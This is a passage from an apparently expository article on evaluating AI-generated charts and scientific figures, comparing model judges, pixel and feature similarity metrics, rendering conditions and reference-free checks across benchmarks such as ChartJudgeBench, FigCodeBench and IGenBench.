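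Wu and colleagues ran several judges up to nine times per case and took the majority verdict, but this helped only a little. GPT-5.2 improved moderately on edits and Gemini 3 Pro improved on copies, while most of the open models gained little or got slightly worse.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt was more promising. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 84.3% of wrong edits, up from 64.0%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 82.5%, up from 69.6%, while the rates for three weaker judges changed by less than five points. But the study doesn't report how many correct edits the judges accepted with these prompts, so they may simply have become stricter about every chart.

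### Did Gemini 3 Pro have an advantage?

Gemini 3 Pro planted the flaws in the pairs and also ranked first at finding them. It may be better at recognising the kinds of flaw it produces, and the pairs can't include flaws it couldn't write.

Its results elsewhere partly support this concern. It led GPT-5.2 by 15 points on the pairs, but by only about one point on copies and zero on edits, where the charts came from several sources. It also matched the labels on flaws of colour and style in more than 98% of pairs, while the students matched them in about 65%. That comparison is unfair to the students because they could also answer that both charts were good or both bad.

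There are also reasons to think much of the lead is real. The instructions specified the flaws closely, such as telling the model to set the axis limit slightly below the highest value, and experts checked the results. In a separate test on 100 charts, Wu and colleagues had five judges each give feedback to METAL, a system that revises its own charts. The average score rose by 7.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and by 2.2 with GPT-5.2. Having a different model plant the flaws would show how much of the 95% depends on which model planted them.

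### Why a judge can track quality and still pass wrong charts

Other studies are more favourable to model judges. In *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (April 2026), Zhang and Liao had GPT-4o compare 300 redrawn charts with the originals and score them from 0 to 100. Three people scored the same charts by the same criteria. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.74, and Zhang and Liao conclude that the judge is a reliable substitute for human assessment. Repeating the judging five times on their full test set barely changed the average scores. All the judging in the study cost $217.60.

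This is compatible with the ChartJudgeBench results. Zhang and Liao also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge, and its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human scores. On ChartJudgeBench, the same model accepted 94% of the correct copies but rejected only 36% of the wrong ones.

One explanation is that correlation ignores a constant difference. If a judge gives every chart 20 points more than people do, the correlation is still 1. But with a pass mark of 80, the judge passes every chart that people scored 60 or higher. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this when 20 students rated charts from Chart2Code. GPT-5-mini's scores mostly rose and fell with the students' ratings but were consistently too high.

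A correlation of 0.74 also leaves room for large errors on individual charts, since a straight-line fit to the judge's scores accounts for only 55% of the variation in the human scores. Averaging over many charts cancels out many of these errors. In *Beyond Static Charts*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of five human raters on 200 samples. The rank correlation was 0.81 for single charts and 0.96 for models' average scores.

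A lenient judge can still rank models correctly. Suppose 50% of model X's charts are correct and 60% of model Y's, and the judge has Gemini 3 Pro's error rates on copies. It accepts 68% of X's charts and 73% of Y's, so Y still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to five. Correcting the two scores for the judge's known error rates would restore the ten-point lead. But 31% of the charts the judge accepts from X are wrong, and neither the verdicts nor the correction identifies which ones.

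These studies also measure different things. The 300 charts all came from one model and varied in many ways, and a judge can get a good correlation by separating the obviously bad ones from the rest, which is easier than rejecting a chart for one misplaced label.

Adding more judges may not help either. In Zhang and Liao's study, the scores of two small open models correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with GPT-4o's but only at about 0.7 with people's, so the three judges probably share some errors.

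### Newer judges and interactive charts

ChartJudgeBench dates from September 2026, but the newest models it tested came out in December 2025. GPT-4o, the judge in Zhang and Liao's study, dates from 2024. Current models may be considerably better at grading redrawn charts.

Bian and colleagues, writing in November 2026, also tested a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Its rank correlation with human judgments on single charts was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o. This suggests progress, but they didn't measure how often the newer judge accepts a wrong chart.

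Another option is to train a judge specifically for this work, as *Visual-ERM* (2026) does. Its model examines rendered charts, tables and vector graphics and identifies which elements are wrong. These findings are easier to check than a score alone.

Bian and colleagues combine a judge with simpler checks. A script reads the text in both images and compares it, and also measures how many colour categories the two images share. GPT-4o scores the data, the visual logic and the style. With every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total is

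score = execution rate × (0.30 · data + 0.20 · text + 0.20 · visual logic + 0.15 · style + 0.15 · colour)

Multiplying by the execution rate prevents a model from getting a high overall score when only a few of its programs run. But the judge's score still carries 65% of the weight inside the brackets.

Their benchmark, ChartInt, also includes interactive charts, which can't be tested with a single picture. A chart may look right but show a box with the wrong number when the user points at a bar. The grader therefore triggers the box through the plotting library, takes a picture and compares it with the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for data fell from 4.69 out of 5 on ordinary copies to 3.57 on these tasks.

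Some requirements can't be checked from an image of the chart. One set of ChartInt tasks requires a program that loads its data from a file, so that the chart can be updated later. A program with the current numbers typed into the code draws the same chart, and a grader could tell the two apart only by checking the code or running it with a different file.

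## Figures compared with a reference image by computed similarity

When the task is to redraw an existing figure, a short program can compare the new image with the original without using a model judge. The score measures only resemblance, and each way of computing it misses different errors.

### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE). For greyscale images with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the program subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them:

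MSE = (1/N) · Σ (x_i − y_i)²

Here N is the number of pixels, and x_i and y_i are the values of pixel i in the two images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match, and cutting the error to a tenth adds 10 dB.

A reference image is white, 100 by 100 pixels, with a black vertical line one pixel wide. In one copy, the line is two pixels too far to the right. The 100 pixels where the line should be are wrong, and so are the 100 pixels where it is, which gives an MSE of 200 / 10,000 = 0.02 and a PSNR of about 17 dB. A second copy is all white. Only the line's 100 pixels are wrong, so its MSE is 0.01 and its PSNR is 20 dB. The blank image scores better, though most people would call the moved line nearly right.

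This matters if the score is also a training reward. Suppose a model has a probability p of placing the line exactly, and otherwise misses. Its expected error is 0.02 · (1 − p) if it draws the line and 0.01 if it doesn't, so drawing the line lowers the expected error only if p is above 50%. A model trained to minimise this error would learn to leave out details that it can't place precisely.

Errors in a chart's data can have very little effect on MSE and PSNR. If a bar in an 800 by 600 pixel chart is black, 40 pixels wide, and 270 pixels high instead of 300, 1,200 of the 480,000 pixels are wrong, which adds 0.0025 to the MSE. A redrawn chart usually has many harmless differences too, such as another font or thicker lines. If these already add up to an MSE of 0.05, the wrong bar lowers the PSNR only from 13.0 to 12.8 dB. A very light grey background (0.9 instead of 1) would add nearly 0.01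 to the MSE, almost four times as much as the wrong bar, without changing any data.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small patches of the two images instead of single pixels. For a patch x in one image and the patch y at the same place in the other, it is

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] · [(2σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

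The terms have these meanings:

- μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of each patch. The first fraction is 1 if they are equal and smaller if they differ.
- σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances, which show how much the brightness varies within each patch.
- σ_xy is the covariance. It is positive if the two patches are light and dark in the same places, and negative if one tends to be dark where the other is light. The second fraction therefore compares contrast and pattern together.
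- C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale, that prevent division by zero when a patch is a single colour.

The program slides a window across both images and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

Two white patches also score 1, so the empty background that fills most of many figures raises the average. In the line example, with windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the SSIM is 0.90 for the moved line and 0.93 for the blank image. The blank image scores higher again because windows that contain both positions of the line have a negative covariance and score −0.16, while a blank patch compared with a line scores about 0. In the bar chart, the wrong bar would lower the SSIM from 1 to 0.997 if everything else were identical.

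*ChatVis* (Peterka, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) tests scripts for 3D scientific visualisation and points out that even a multi-scale version of SSIM doesn't allow for shifts between the images. SSIM can also miss colour errors, because many programs compute it on greyscale versions, where two colours of equal brightness look the same.

### Comparing a network's features

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. It compares the network's responses at each location in several layers, from early layers that respond to edges to later ones that respond to larger shapes. Its developers weighted these responses to match people's judgments of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS is a distance, so lower is better. It is less sensitive to small shifts than a pixel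 comparison, but it does not account for what a bar's height or an axis label means.

CLIP and DINO similarity go further and reduce each whole image to a list of numbers, a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, so its vector mostly reflects the subject and type of picture. Two bar charts about the same topic can get a high similarity score even if their values differ. DINO was trained on images alone to produce similar vectors for different crops of the same picture, and it retains more visual detail. Both can miss exact positions, the number of items and small text. Common versions first shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes most axis labels unreadable.

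### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Tang, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *IGENBENCH* that pixel similarity is almost useless for judging whether an infographic is correct. They wrote 600 prompts based on published infographics, and ten image-generation models each drew one picture per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 5,259 yes/no questions about each model's pictures, such as whether a chart shows exactly nine named car brands. The share of "yes" answers is the question accuracy.

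They also compared each picture with the published infographic behind its prompt. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with question accuracy was 0.05 for SSIM and 0.08 for PSNR. The feature-based measures did somewhat better, at −0.22 for LPIPS (negative because a low LPIPS means a close match) and 0.30 for CLIP. These values supposedly cover 7,096 pictures, although 600 prompts and ten models make only 6,000.

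Z-Image-Turbo and Nano Banana Pro had the same average CLIP similarity, 0.80, but their question accuracies were 35% and 90%. FLUX.1-dev had the highest PSNR of the ten models and the lowest accuracy, 10%.

FigCodeBench seems to show the opposite. In *From Pixel to Coding* (October 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave 6,194 scientific figures to 24 models and asked for Python, Matlab, R or LaTeX code to reproduce them. A panel of three model judges scored each result from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between SSIM and the panel's scores was 0.79 for Python, 0.76 for Matlab, 0.72 for R and 0.55 for LaTeX. For LPIPS, it ranged from −0.63 to −0.89.

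Chen and colleagues conclude that their measures agree well with human preferences, but the human evidence is indirect. Twelve experts scored 1,000 pairs of figures, and their scores correlated at 0.83 with the panel's. Nobody compared the experts' scores with SSIM or the other computed measures.

### Averages hide errors on single figures

The results differ partly because IGenBench correlates scores for single pictures, while FigCodeBench appears to correlate the average scores of the 24 models. Averaging over hundreds of pictures cancels out many errors, as it did for the model judges of redrawn charts.

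The averages that Tang and colleagues published allow the same analysis for IGenBench. Across the ten models, the rank correlation with question accuracy is 0.72 for CLIP and −0.80 for LPIPS, about as strong as in FigCodeBench, but −0.15 for SSIM and −0.11 for PSNR. Averaging therefore explains the disagreement about feature-based measures but not the one about pixel-level measures.

Similarity metrics also correlate more strongly with human ratings of vector graphics when scores are averaged by model. In *SVGauge* (Zini, Frigieri and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote drawings in SVG, a format that describes shapes in text, and 40 people rated how well the drawings matched the prompts. For single drawings, the rank correlation with the ratings was −0.14 for LPIPS and 0.35 for DINO similarity. For the eight models' averages, it was −0.76 for LPIPS and 0.76 for DINO similarity.

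SVGauge itself introduces a new measure for such drawings that combines two comparisons. One uses a network adapted to vector graphics to compute the new drawing's similarity to a reference drawing. The other compares the prompt with a captioning model's description of the new drawing. The combined measure raised the rank correlation to 0.48 for single drawings and 0.91 for the averages. The single-drawing correlations may understate how well all these measures perform, because the dataset has about one rating per drawing, and one person's rating is noisy.

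### Failed programs inflate the agreement

FigCodeBench also differs from IGenBench in that its models write code, which can fail to run. A program that fails gets zero from the panel and lowers the model's SSIM, so the two scores would agree to some extent even if SSIM were unrelated to the quality of the figures the working programs produced.

LaTeX shows how large this effect can be. The share of programs that ran varied from 16% to 88%, and every model's SSIM was between 0.76 and 0.83 times that share. From the published averages, the rank correlation with the panel's scores works out at 0.92 for SSIM and 0.89 for the share of programs that ran. Checking the pictures thus added very little to counting the programs that worked. (The 0.92 doesn't match the 0.55 in the paper, so Chen and colleagues may have calculated theirs from different data.)

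Dividing both scores by the share of programs that ran gives the averages for the figures that rendered. The rank correlation for SSIM then falls from 0.92 to 0.31 in LaTeX and from 0.84 to 0.59 in Python, where far fewer programs failed. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rendered LaTeX figures had an average SSIM of 0.83, slightly above the 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the panel gave Qwen's figures an average of about 60 and Gemini's about 85.

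### Is it the task or the yardstick?

The remaining difference could come from the task. The IGenBench prompts leave out colours and fonts, so a correct infographic may look very different from the published one. In FigCodeBench, the model receives the original and has to copy it, so a difference in pixels is more likely to be a mistake.

The difference could also come from the scores that the similarity measures are compared with. IGenBench's questions are about content, while FigCodeBench's panel scores how closely the chart type, layout, text, data and style match the original. Because the panel is also judging resemblance, a similarity measure should agree with it more easily. Both benchmarks' scores also depend on model judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with people on 12% of the IGenBench questions about how sizes and positions represent the data, mostly because it missed errors.

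Separating the two explanations requires an exact-copying task with a strict test of correctness, which *TriGeoBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides. Models used TikZ, LaTeX's drawing language, to redraw geometry figures from Chinese school exams, and people judged whether each result was visually and mathematically faithful.

LLaVA-OneVision-72B had the highest average SSIM of the nine large models, 0.89, but only 4.1% of its figures were faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average SSIM of 0.86, and 73.7% of its figures were faithful. CLIP scores could be just as misleading. GLM-4.5V and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal scores, 0.95 and 0.94, but 7.5% of GLM-4.5V's figures were faithful, compared with 43.9% of GPT-5.4's. Wang and colleagues attribute such high scores for flawed figures to the large blank areas and sparse lines of geometry drawings.

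For each study, the table gives rank correlations between models' average scores, with the sign for LPIPS reversed so that a positive number always means agreement. Except in the SVGauge row, the correlations are calculated from published averages. The FigCodeBench rows cover only figures that rendered.

| Benchmark | Task | Yardstick | Models | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
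| IGenBench | New design from text | Questions about content | 10 | −0.15 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – |
| SVGauge | New drawing from text | People's ratings | 8 | – | 0.76 | – | 0.76 |
| TriGeoBench | Exact copy | People's verdicts | 9 | 0.42 | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| FigCodeBench, Python | Exact copy | Model panel | 24 | 0.59 | 0.79 | – | – |
| FigCodeBench, LaTeX | Exact copy | Model panel | 24 | 0.31 | 0.85 | – | – |

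For the feature-based measures, neither the task nor the source of the correctness verdicts seems to matter much, since every correlation is between 0.72 and 0.85. The task probably does matter for SSIM, which had no useful relation to correctness when models designed something new and a weak to moderate one when they copied. The source of the verdicts made no obvious difference to SSIM, since the human verdicts in TriGeoBench gave a correlation between the two from the FigCodeBench panel. These conclusions about SSIM are tentative because, with only ten models, a correlation of −0.15 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.5.

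### Comparing the objects that the code draws

Another approach is to compare what the two programs drew. This resembles the element comparison for matplotlib charts, but Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagram-MMU*, extend it to circuits, molecules, geometry and other diagrams in TikZ. They compile the generated code and the reference code, convert both results to SVG, and extract a list of objects such as circles, paths and text labels. An F1 score then measures how well the two lists match on each of four properties:

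- type, such as a circle or a rectangle
- text, which must match exactly
- colour, by how different two colours look to people
- position, by whether the boxes around two objects overlap enough.

For position, the overlapping area must be at least 30% of the total area that the two boxes cover. Two boxes 40 units wide and 20 high match if one is 20 units to the right of the other, because they share 400 of the 1,200 square units they cover together, or 33%. If the offset is 25 units, they share 300 of 1,300, or 23%, and don't match.

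In the line example, this comparison correctly ranks the moved line above the blank image. The moved line has the right type and colour and fails only on position, while the blank image contains no objects and fails on everything.

It also reveals errors that image similarity scores miss. GPT-5.2's redrawn diagrams scored 75 out of 100 on image similarity (the average of SSIM and CLIP). They scored between 62 and 71 for type, text and colour, but 8 for position. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similar, with 74 for image similarity and 9 for position.

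Diagrams with a position score of 8 may still have been readable. Thin lines and small labels have small boxes, which stop overlapping after a tiny shift. Unless the grader aligns the two drawings first, a diagram drawn at a slightly larger scale can also fail on most of its objects, even though every part is in the right place relative to the others.

Bo and colleagues grade edits with separate scores for the objects that should change and those that should stay the same. The separate scores address the side effects that model judges of edited charts often overlooked. GPT-5.2 averaged 56 on the objects it should have preserved and 31 on those it should have changed.

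### Rendering conditions

A similarity score is meaningful only if both programs run under the same conditions. Otherwise it partly measures the computer's settings. FigCodeBench runs all code in containers and fixes these conditions:

- Fonts. If a font is missing, the system substitutes another, which changes the width of the labels and can shift the rest of the figure.
- Canvas size and resolution. Pixel comparisons need images of equal size. Stretching one to fit distorts it, and adding white margins to both raises the SSIM.
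- Software versions. A new version of a plotting library or its renderer can change default colours, spacing or the smoothing of edges.
- Data and random seeds. A scatter plot of random points can't match the original unless the program draws the same random numbers.

The prompt also has to give the model any information it can't get from the picture. In FigCodeBench, the prompt includes the figure's width and height, the packages, the dataset and the random seed.

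Cropping can distort the comparison even if everything else is fixed. The prompts in Diagram-MMU specify a LaTeX document type that trims the page to the drawing, leaving a five-point border. If a model adds one label to the left of a diagram, the trimmed page becomes wider and everything else moves to the right. A fixed canvas avoids this, but then a label can run off the edge.

A simple check is to run the reference code again and compare the result with the stored reference image, because any difference must come from the setup.

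### Code that doesn't render

A benchmark also needs a rule for programs that produce no image. Peterka and colleagues, like Chart2Code, average only over the scripts that ran, while FigCodeBench counts failures against the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning produced a figure for only 16% of the LaTeX tasks. Its average SSIM was 0.12 over all tasks but about 0.79 over the figures that rendered, the same as GPT-5.4's.

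Leaving programs that fail to compile out of the similarity score can make an improved model look worse. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B to write TikZ, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 29% to 88%, and the share of its figures that people judged faithful rose from 0.3% to 15%, but its SSIM fell from 0.90 to 0.82. One likely reason is that the untrained model's few working programs were for simple figures with a lot of white space.

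When an average includes failed programs, readers may mistake the failures for bad pictures. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's average colour error rose from 17 in Python to 60 in Matlab, and suggest that the model used invented colour schemes. But only 45% of its Matlab programs ran, and the published averages fit a rule that gives each failure a colour error of 100. Under that rule, the average error for programs that ran is about 9 in Python and 10 in Matlab, so the colours were nearly as accurate in Matlab as in Python. Reporting both the share of programs that ran and the average for rendered figures would avoid this confusion.

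Some generated code runs but draws nothing. Zini and colleagues left out invalid SVG code but kept blank drawings and gave them the lowest human rating. Blanks made up 65% of Gemma 2 9B's drawings and none of GPT-4o's. A pixel-level measure might have scored some of those blanks quite well, so a grader should detect them separately.

Chen and colleagues also propose a single score that combines failures, image similarity and the length of the code:

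score = E · Q / max(1, L_generated / L_reference)

E is 1 if the program produces a figure and 0 if it doesn't. Q combines PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and colour error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two L terms are the lengths of the programs in tokens. A figure with a Q of 0.8 gets 0.4 if its code is twice as long as the reference. This rewards short programs, which may be useful to a developer, but length doesn't measure the figure's quality. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest combined score in R, although its panel score was 49 and the best model's was 73.

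### Where computed similarity works well

Computed measures avoid several weaknesses of model judges. With fixed software and network weights, they give the same pair of images the same score every time. The order of the images doesn't change the score, so there is no position effect. The measures don't use information about who wrote the code, and a comment that praises the code can't affect them because it doesn't appear in the image.

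These metrics also take little computation. SSIM and PSNR need only simple arithmetic, and LPIPS, CLIP and DINO use networks that are small by current standards. By comparison, scoring every FigCodeBench result for the 24 models with a panel of three judges takes about 446,000 model calls, minus those for figures that didn't render.

These strengths matter most when only one image can be right. Suppose a developer reorganises a plotting script and wants to confirm that its output hasn't changed. Under fixed rendering conditions, the new image should match the old one exactly, so the pass mark can be an MSE of zero, and a chart with even one wrong bar would fail.

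## New scientific figures that have no reference image

Many papers include a method figure, a diagram of boxes and arrows that shows how the parts of a system fit together. Language and image models can now design one from the paper's text. Many different figures would be right for the same paper, so a grader can't simply measure how close the result is to a target image.

### Why the authors' own figure is a poor standard

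Benchmarks for this task use published papers, so a figure by the authors usually exists. But *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) points out that a correct diagram of an engineered immune cell may put the cell on the left or the right and draw its receptor in different ways. A similarity score would penalise every choice that differs from the authors' figure.

A paper's original figure can also be wrong. For *Code2Figure* (Kawada, Morita and colleagues, 2026), five researchers checked the method figures of 550 computer science papers. Of these, 31.5% contained at least one claim that contradicted the released code, although only 2.5% contradicted the paper's text. One figure adds a gradient that the code subtracts. A model that drew the subtraction correctly would lose points for differing from the original.

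Readers don't always prefer the figures that a paper's authors made. In *SciFig*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that designs method figures and had 60 people compare pairs of figures for the same paper. The paper authors' own figures won 54.4% of their comparisons and ranked fifth among eight sources, while SciFig's won 81.4%.

### How well a judge agreed with experts in GenFig1

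In *GENFIG1*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine researchers rank six figures for each of 106 papers. One was the paper's own "Figure 1", three came from the image model GPT-Image-1, and two were SVG drawings by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 then scored each figure from 0 to 10 on six aspects, given only the figure and its caption.

The team used Kendall's tau to compare the scores with the researchers' average ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order.

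| Measure | Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---:|
| Judge: information density | 0.71 |
| Judge: clarity | 0.68 |
| Judge: interest | 0.68 |
| Judge: aesthetics | 0.63 |
| Judge: faithfulness | 0.59 |
| Share of the caption's main ideas that a model finds in the figure | 0.55 |
| DINO similarity to the authors' figure | 0.36 |
| Judge: legibility | 0.30 |

The judge agreed with people better than the other two metrics did on five of the six aspects. Even the 0.36 for DINO similarity is inflated, because the authors' figure gets a perfect score for matching itself and people usually ranked it first.

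Two researchers agreed with each other at 0.50, less than most of these scores agreed with people. As with GPT-4 in 2023, matching the average of several people is easier than matching one person.

The six figures were also easy to tell apart. On average, people put the authors' figure first, then the three from the image model, then the two SVG drawings. If people always ranked them this way, a judge that put the three groups in the right order but guessed the order within each would have an expected tau of 11/15, or 0.73, because 11 of the 15 possible pairs of figures are from different groups. The best result in the table is therefore weak evidence that the judge can detect errors in figures of similar quality.

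Guan and colleagues suggest that the judge did badly on legibility because it reads small text and labels poorly. But the researchers ranked the figures only overall and never rated legibility. The judge rated the SVG drawings about as legible as the image model's figures, and that rating may be correct, since a figure with sharp text can still explain the paper badly.

### Eight checks that need neither a reference nor a judge

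Huang and colleagues also grade figures with eight measurements of the rendered image:

| Check | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Share of components that stand out enough from the background |
| Colour harmony | How well the main colours fit a standard set of matching hues |
| Use of space | Share of the canvas inside the smallest box around all the content |
| Ink | Share of the drawn pixels that the program doesn't classify as decoration |
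| Overlap | Share of component pairs whose boxes don't intersect |
| Even spacing | How evenly the empty space is spread over an 8 by 8 grid |
| Font size | How consistent the heights of the text are |
| Font style | How consistent the thickness of the lettering is |

The contrast check uses a rule from web accessibility guidelines, which require a ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

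Here L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and the darker colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. A grey with pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a luminance of ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, except for very dark greys. Grey text with a value of 119 out of 255 has v = 0.467 and a luminance of 0.184. Its contrast with white is 1.05 / 0.234 = 4.48, so it just fails. Text one step darker, at 118, passes with 4.54.

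SciFig's version doesn't always measure the contrast that a reader sees. According to its published formulas, it compares each component's typical colour with a single background colour for the whole figure. For example, black text in a light yellow box has a contrast of 20 with the box, but if the page is white, the program compares the yellow with the white, gets 1.05 and fails the component. Black text in a navy box has a contrast of only 1.3 with the box, but the component passes because the navy has a contrast of 16 with the page.

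The overlap check barely penalizes a single collision, even one that makes labels unreadable. A figure with 20 components has 190 pairs, so if two labels collide and nobody can read them, the score falls only from 1 to 0.995. Every system in the study scored at least 9.7 out of 10 on this check.

The average score on the eight checks poorly predicts which figures people prefer. Paper2Poster, a poster generator that the team adapted for this task, averaged 9.2 out of 10, slightly above the authors' own figures, but won only 7.3% of its comparisons. Across the eight sources that people compared, the rank correlation between average check score and win rate is −0.19, compared with 0.96 for a rubric of 20 yes/no questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered.

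The checks also cannot detect errors of meaning. An arrow drawn backwards, from the output to the input, leaves the colours, spacing and lettering almost unchanged. SciFig's failures include a graph with a missing node and a wrong formula for a training loss, both in figures with a tidy layout. Its feedback rounds, in which a vision model reviews the figure, corrected spacing and alignment more reliably than such mistakes.

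A model judge can miss a wrong arrow too. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) tested vision models on 15 diagrams with arrows that didn't point to the right, and the best model answered 40% correctly. The test was small, and it was deliberately hard because it used a pattern common in the models' earlier mistakes.

### Yes/no questions about parts and relations

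Chen's SciDraw-Bench (June 2026) has no reference images. Each of its 32 tasks combines a prompt with a list of what any correct figure must contain, such as labels, components and relations. One relation might be that the protein PTEN inhibits the molecule PIP3. Two judges, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, answer yes or no for each required component and relation, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

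The benchmark still combines the yes/no result with three other scores, giving it a weight of 30% in the overall score. If a figure meets nine of ten requirements but fails the tenth by drawing a relation backwards, the overall score falls by only 0.03 out of 1, although readers would learn something false from the figure.

A program compares each required label with the text in the image, which a vision model transcribed in the pilot study. It accepts a label if fewer than 30% of the characters differ. This tolerates small reading errors, but the names of two different molecules, "PIP2" and "PIP3", differ by only one character in four, or 25%. The program would therefore count PIP3 as present in a figure that showed only PIP2, with a small deduction for the wrong character.

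The pilot covered eight tasks and three systems. SciDraw AI, which shares the benchmark's name, met 98% of the requirements, compared with 80% for Qwen-Image and 64% for Ideogram v3. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.62, and Chen had not yet compared them with human ratings.

*SciIR* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for scientific illustrations. Gemini 3 Pro writes a question for each scientific term and further questions about invented details. The questions are grouped into categories such as structure and process, and one "no" fails the figure in that category. On 200 figures, the checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the average rating of three people, compared with 0.35 for CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between a picture and its text.

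The strict rule reflects how much damage one error in a figure can do, but as with flaky tests, even a judge that is rarely wrong becomes more likely to make a mistake as the number of questions grows. If a judge had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each correct detail, it would pass a perfect figure with ten questions only 74% of the time.

The questions can be faulty. For SciFig, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 yes/no questions about each paper's method, and three other models answered them from the figure alone. The models' answers matched the key 64% of the time on the papers' original figures, compared with 75% on SciFig's figures. Huang and colleagues suggest that the original figures scored lower because authors leave out details for simplicity. But the prompt told Claude to take the answers from the original figure and to ask only what a figure can show. Many of the mismatches must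 therefore be errors in the questions, the key or the models' reading of the figures.

When people write or check the questions, a good model judge can answer them about as reliably as a person. Annotators for *Code2Figure* used the code to list what each figure must and must not show. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with human researchers on 86% of these items, and two researchers agreed with each other on 85%. Both rates were 78% when they chose which of two figures was more readable or attractive. Neither the judge nor the researchers saw the code, so the comparison tests how well they read the figures, not whether the lists were right.

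### Asking again after a low score

*CRAFTER* (2026) uses three judges to grade CraftEditor, a tool that converts finished figures into editable SVG files. Each judge compares the conversion with the original picture and scores it from 0 to 10. If a judge's overall score is below 3, the grader runs that judge once more and keeps the higher score. This seems a reasonable precaution, because a judge sometimes gives a decent figure a very low score.

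This rule can only raise scores. Suppose a judge gives a poor conversion a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, so its average is 3. Under the rule, the final score is 2 only if both attempts give 2, which happens 25% of the time. The average rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5.

Averaging the two scores after a low one would reduce the bias but not remove it. The example's average would still be 3.25, because the grader would recheck unluckily low scores but not luckily high ones. To avoid this bias, the decision to ask again must not depend on the score. A grader could ask every judge twice about every figure and average the results, or take the median of the three judges, which limits the effect of one stray score.

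The rule probably didn't create CraftEditor's lead. CraftEditor averaged 8.04, and its two rivals averaged 6.91 and 3.69. The weakest system probably had the most scores below 3, so it would have gained the most from second chances. The rule more likely made the gap look smaller and bad conversions look better than they were. The paper doesn't report how often the grader asked again.

### What a program can compute and what needs judgement

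Programs can measure contrast, overlap and font size, provided they compare the right colours and don't hide a serious fault in an average. They can also check labels and arrows if someone supplies a list of what the figure should contain.

| Requirement | What a program can compute | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Contrast, size and collisions | Whether the wording makes sense |
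| Correct labels | Whether each listed label appears | Which labels the figure needs |
| Correct arrows | Where each arrow starts and ends, if the file records it | Which connections the method has |
| Correct details inside a component | Little, if the component is a picture | Whether the picture or formula is right |
| A clear explanation | Very little | What to emphasise and what to leave out |

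How a grader can check arrows depends on the file format. SciFig represents a figure as components and directed connections and saves it in an editable file. A program could read an arrow's direction from such a file without a vision model. If there is only an image, a grader must first reconstruct the connections. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) does this and compares the resulting graph with a correct one, but an arrow misread during reconstruction would make a correct figure look wrong.

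When a method exists as code, the code can supply some of the correct answers for grading a figure of it. Kawada and colleagues changed one operation in a paper's code, had each system draw the figure again, and asked a judge the same multiple-choice question about both figures. A system got credit only if the judge's answer was right both times, so a figure that just repeated the paper's text would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, writing SVG directly, succeeded on 62.5% of the changes. The team's own system, which uses the same model but first builds a graph and checks it against the code, succeeded on about 85%. People still had to verify the questions and the answer key.

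People still have to decide whether a figure is good enough to publish, but we can measure how much work it needs. In *LiveFigure*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the changes people made before they would use a figure. People accepted 80% of LiveFigure's editable figures after at most 17 changes. They accepted 24% of the figures from the image model Nano Banana, which they couldn't edit in the same way. The two systems had almost the same automatic quality scores, 7.89 and 7.87 out of 10, but people preferred LiveFigure's figures in 69% of direct comparisons according to the results section, or 60% according to the abstract.

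## Combining a judge with mechanical checks: mathematical statements in Lean

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the textbook formula it came from. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine model judges with two mechanical checks to test for this match. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. So far, language-model agents have written Lean statements for 1,326 of its 8,833 numbered equations. Of these, 1,142 have a complete proof, but only 641 have passed the checks.

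### The three checks

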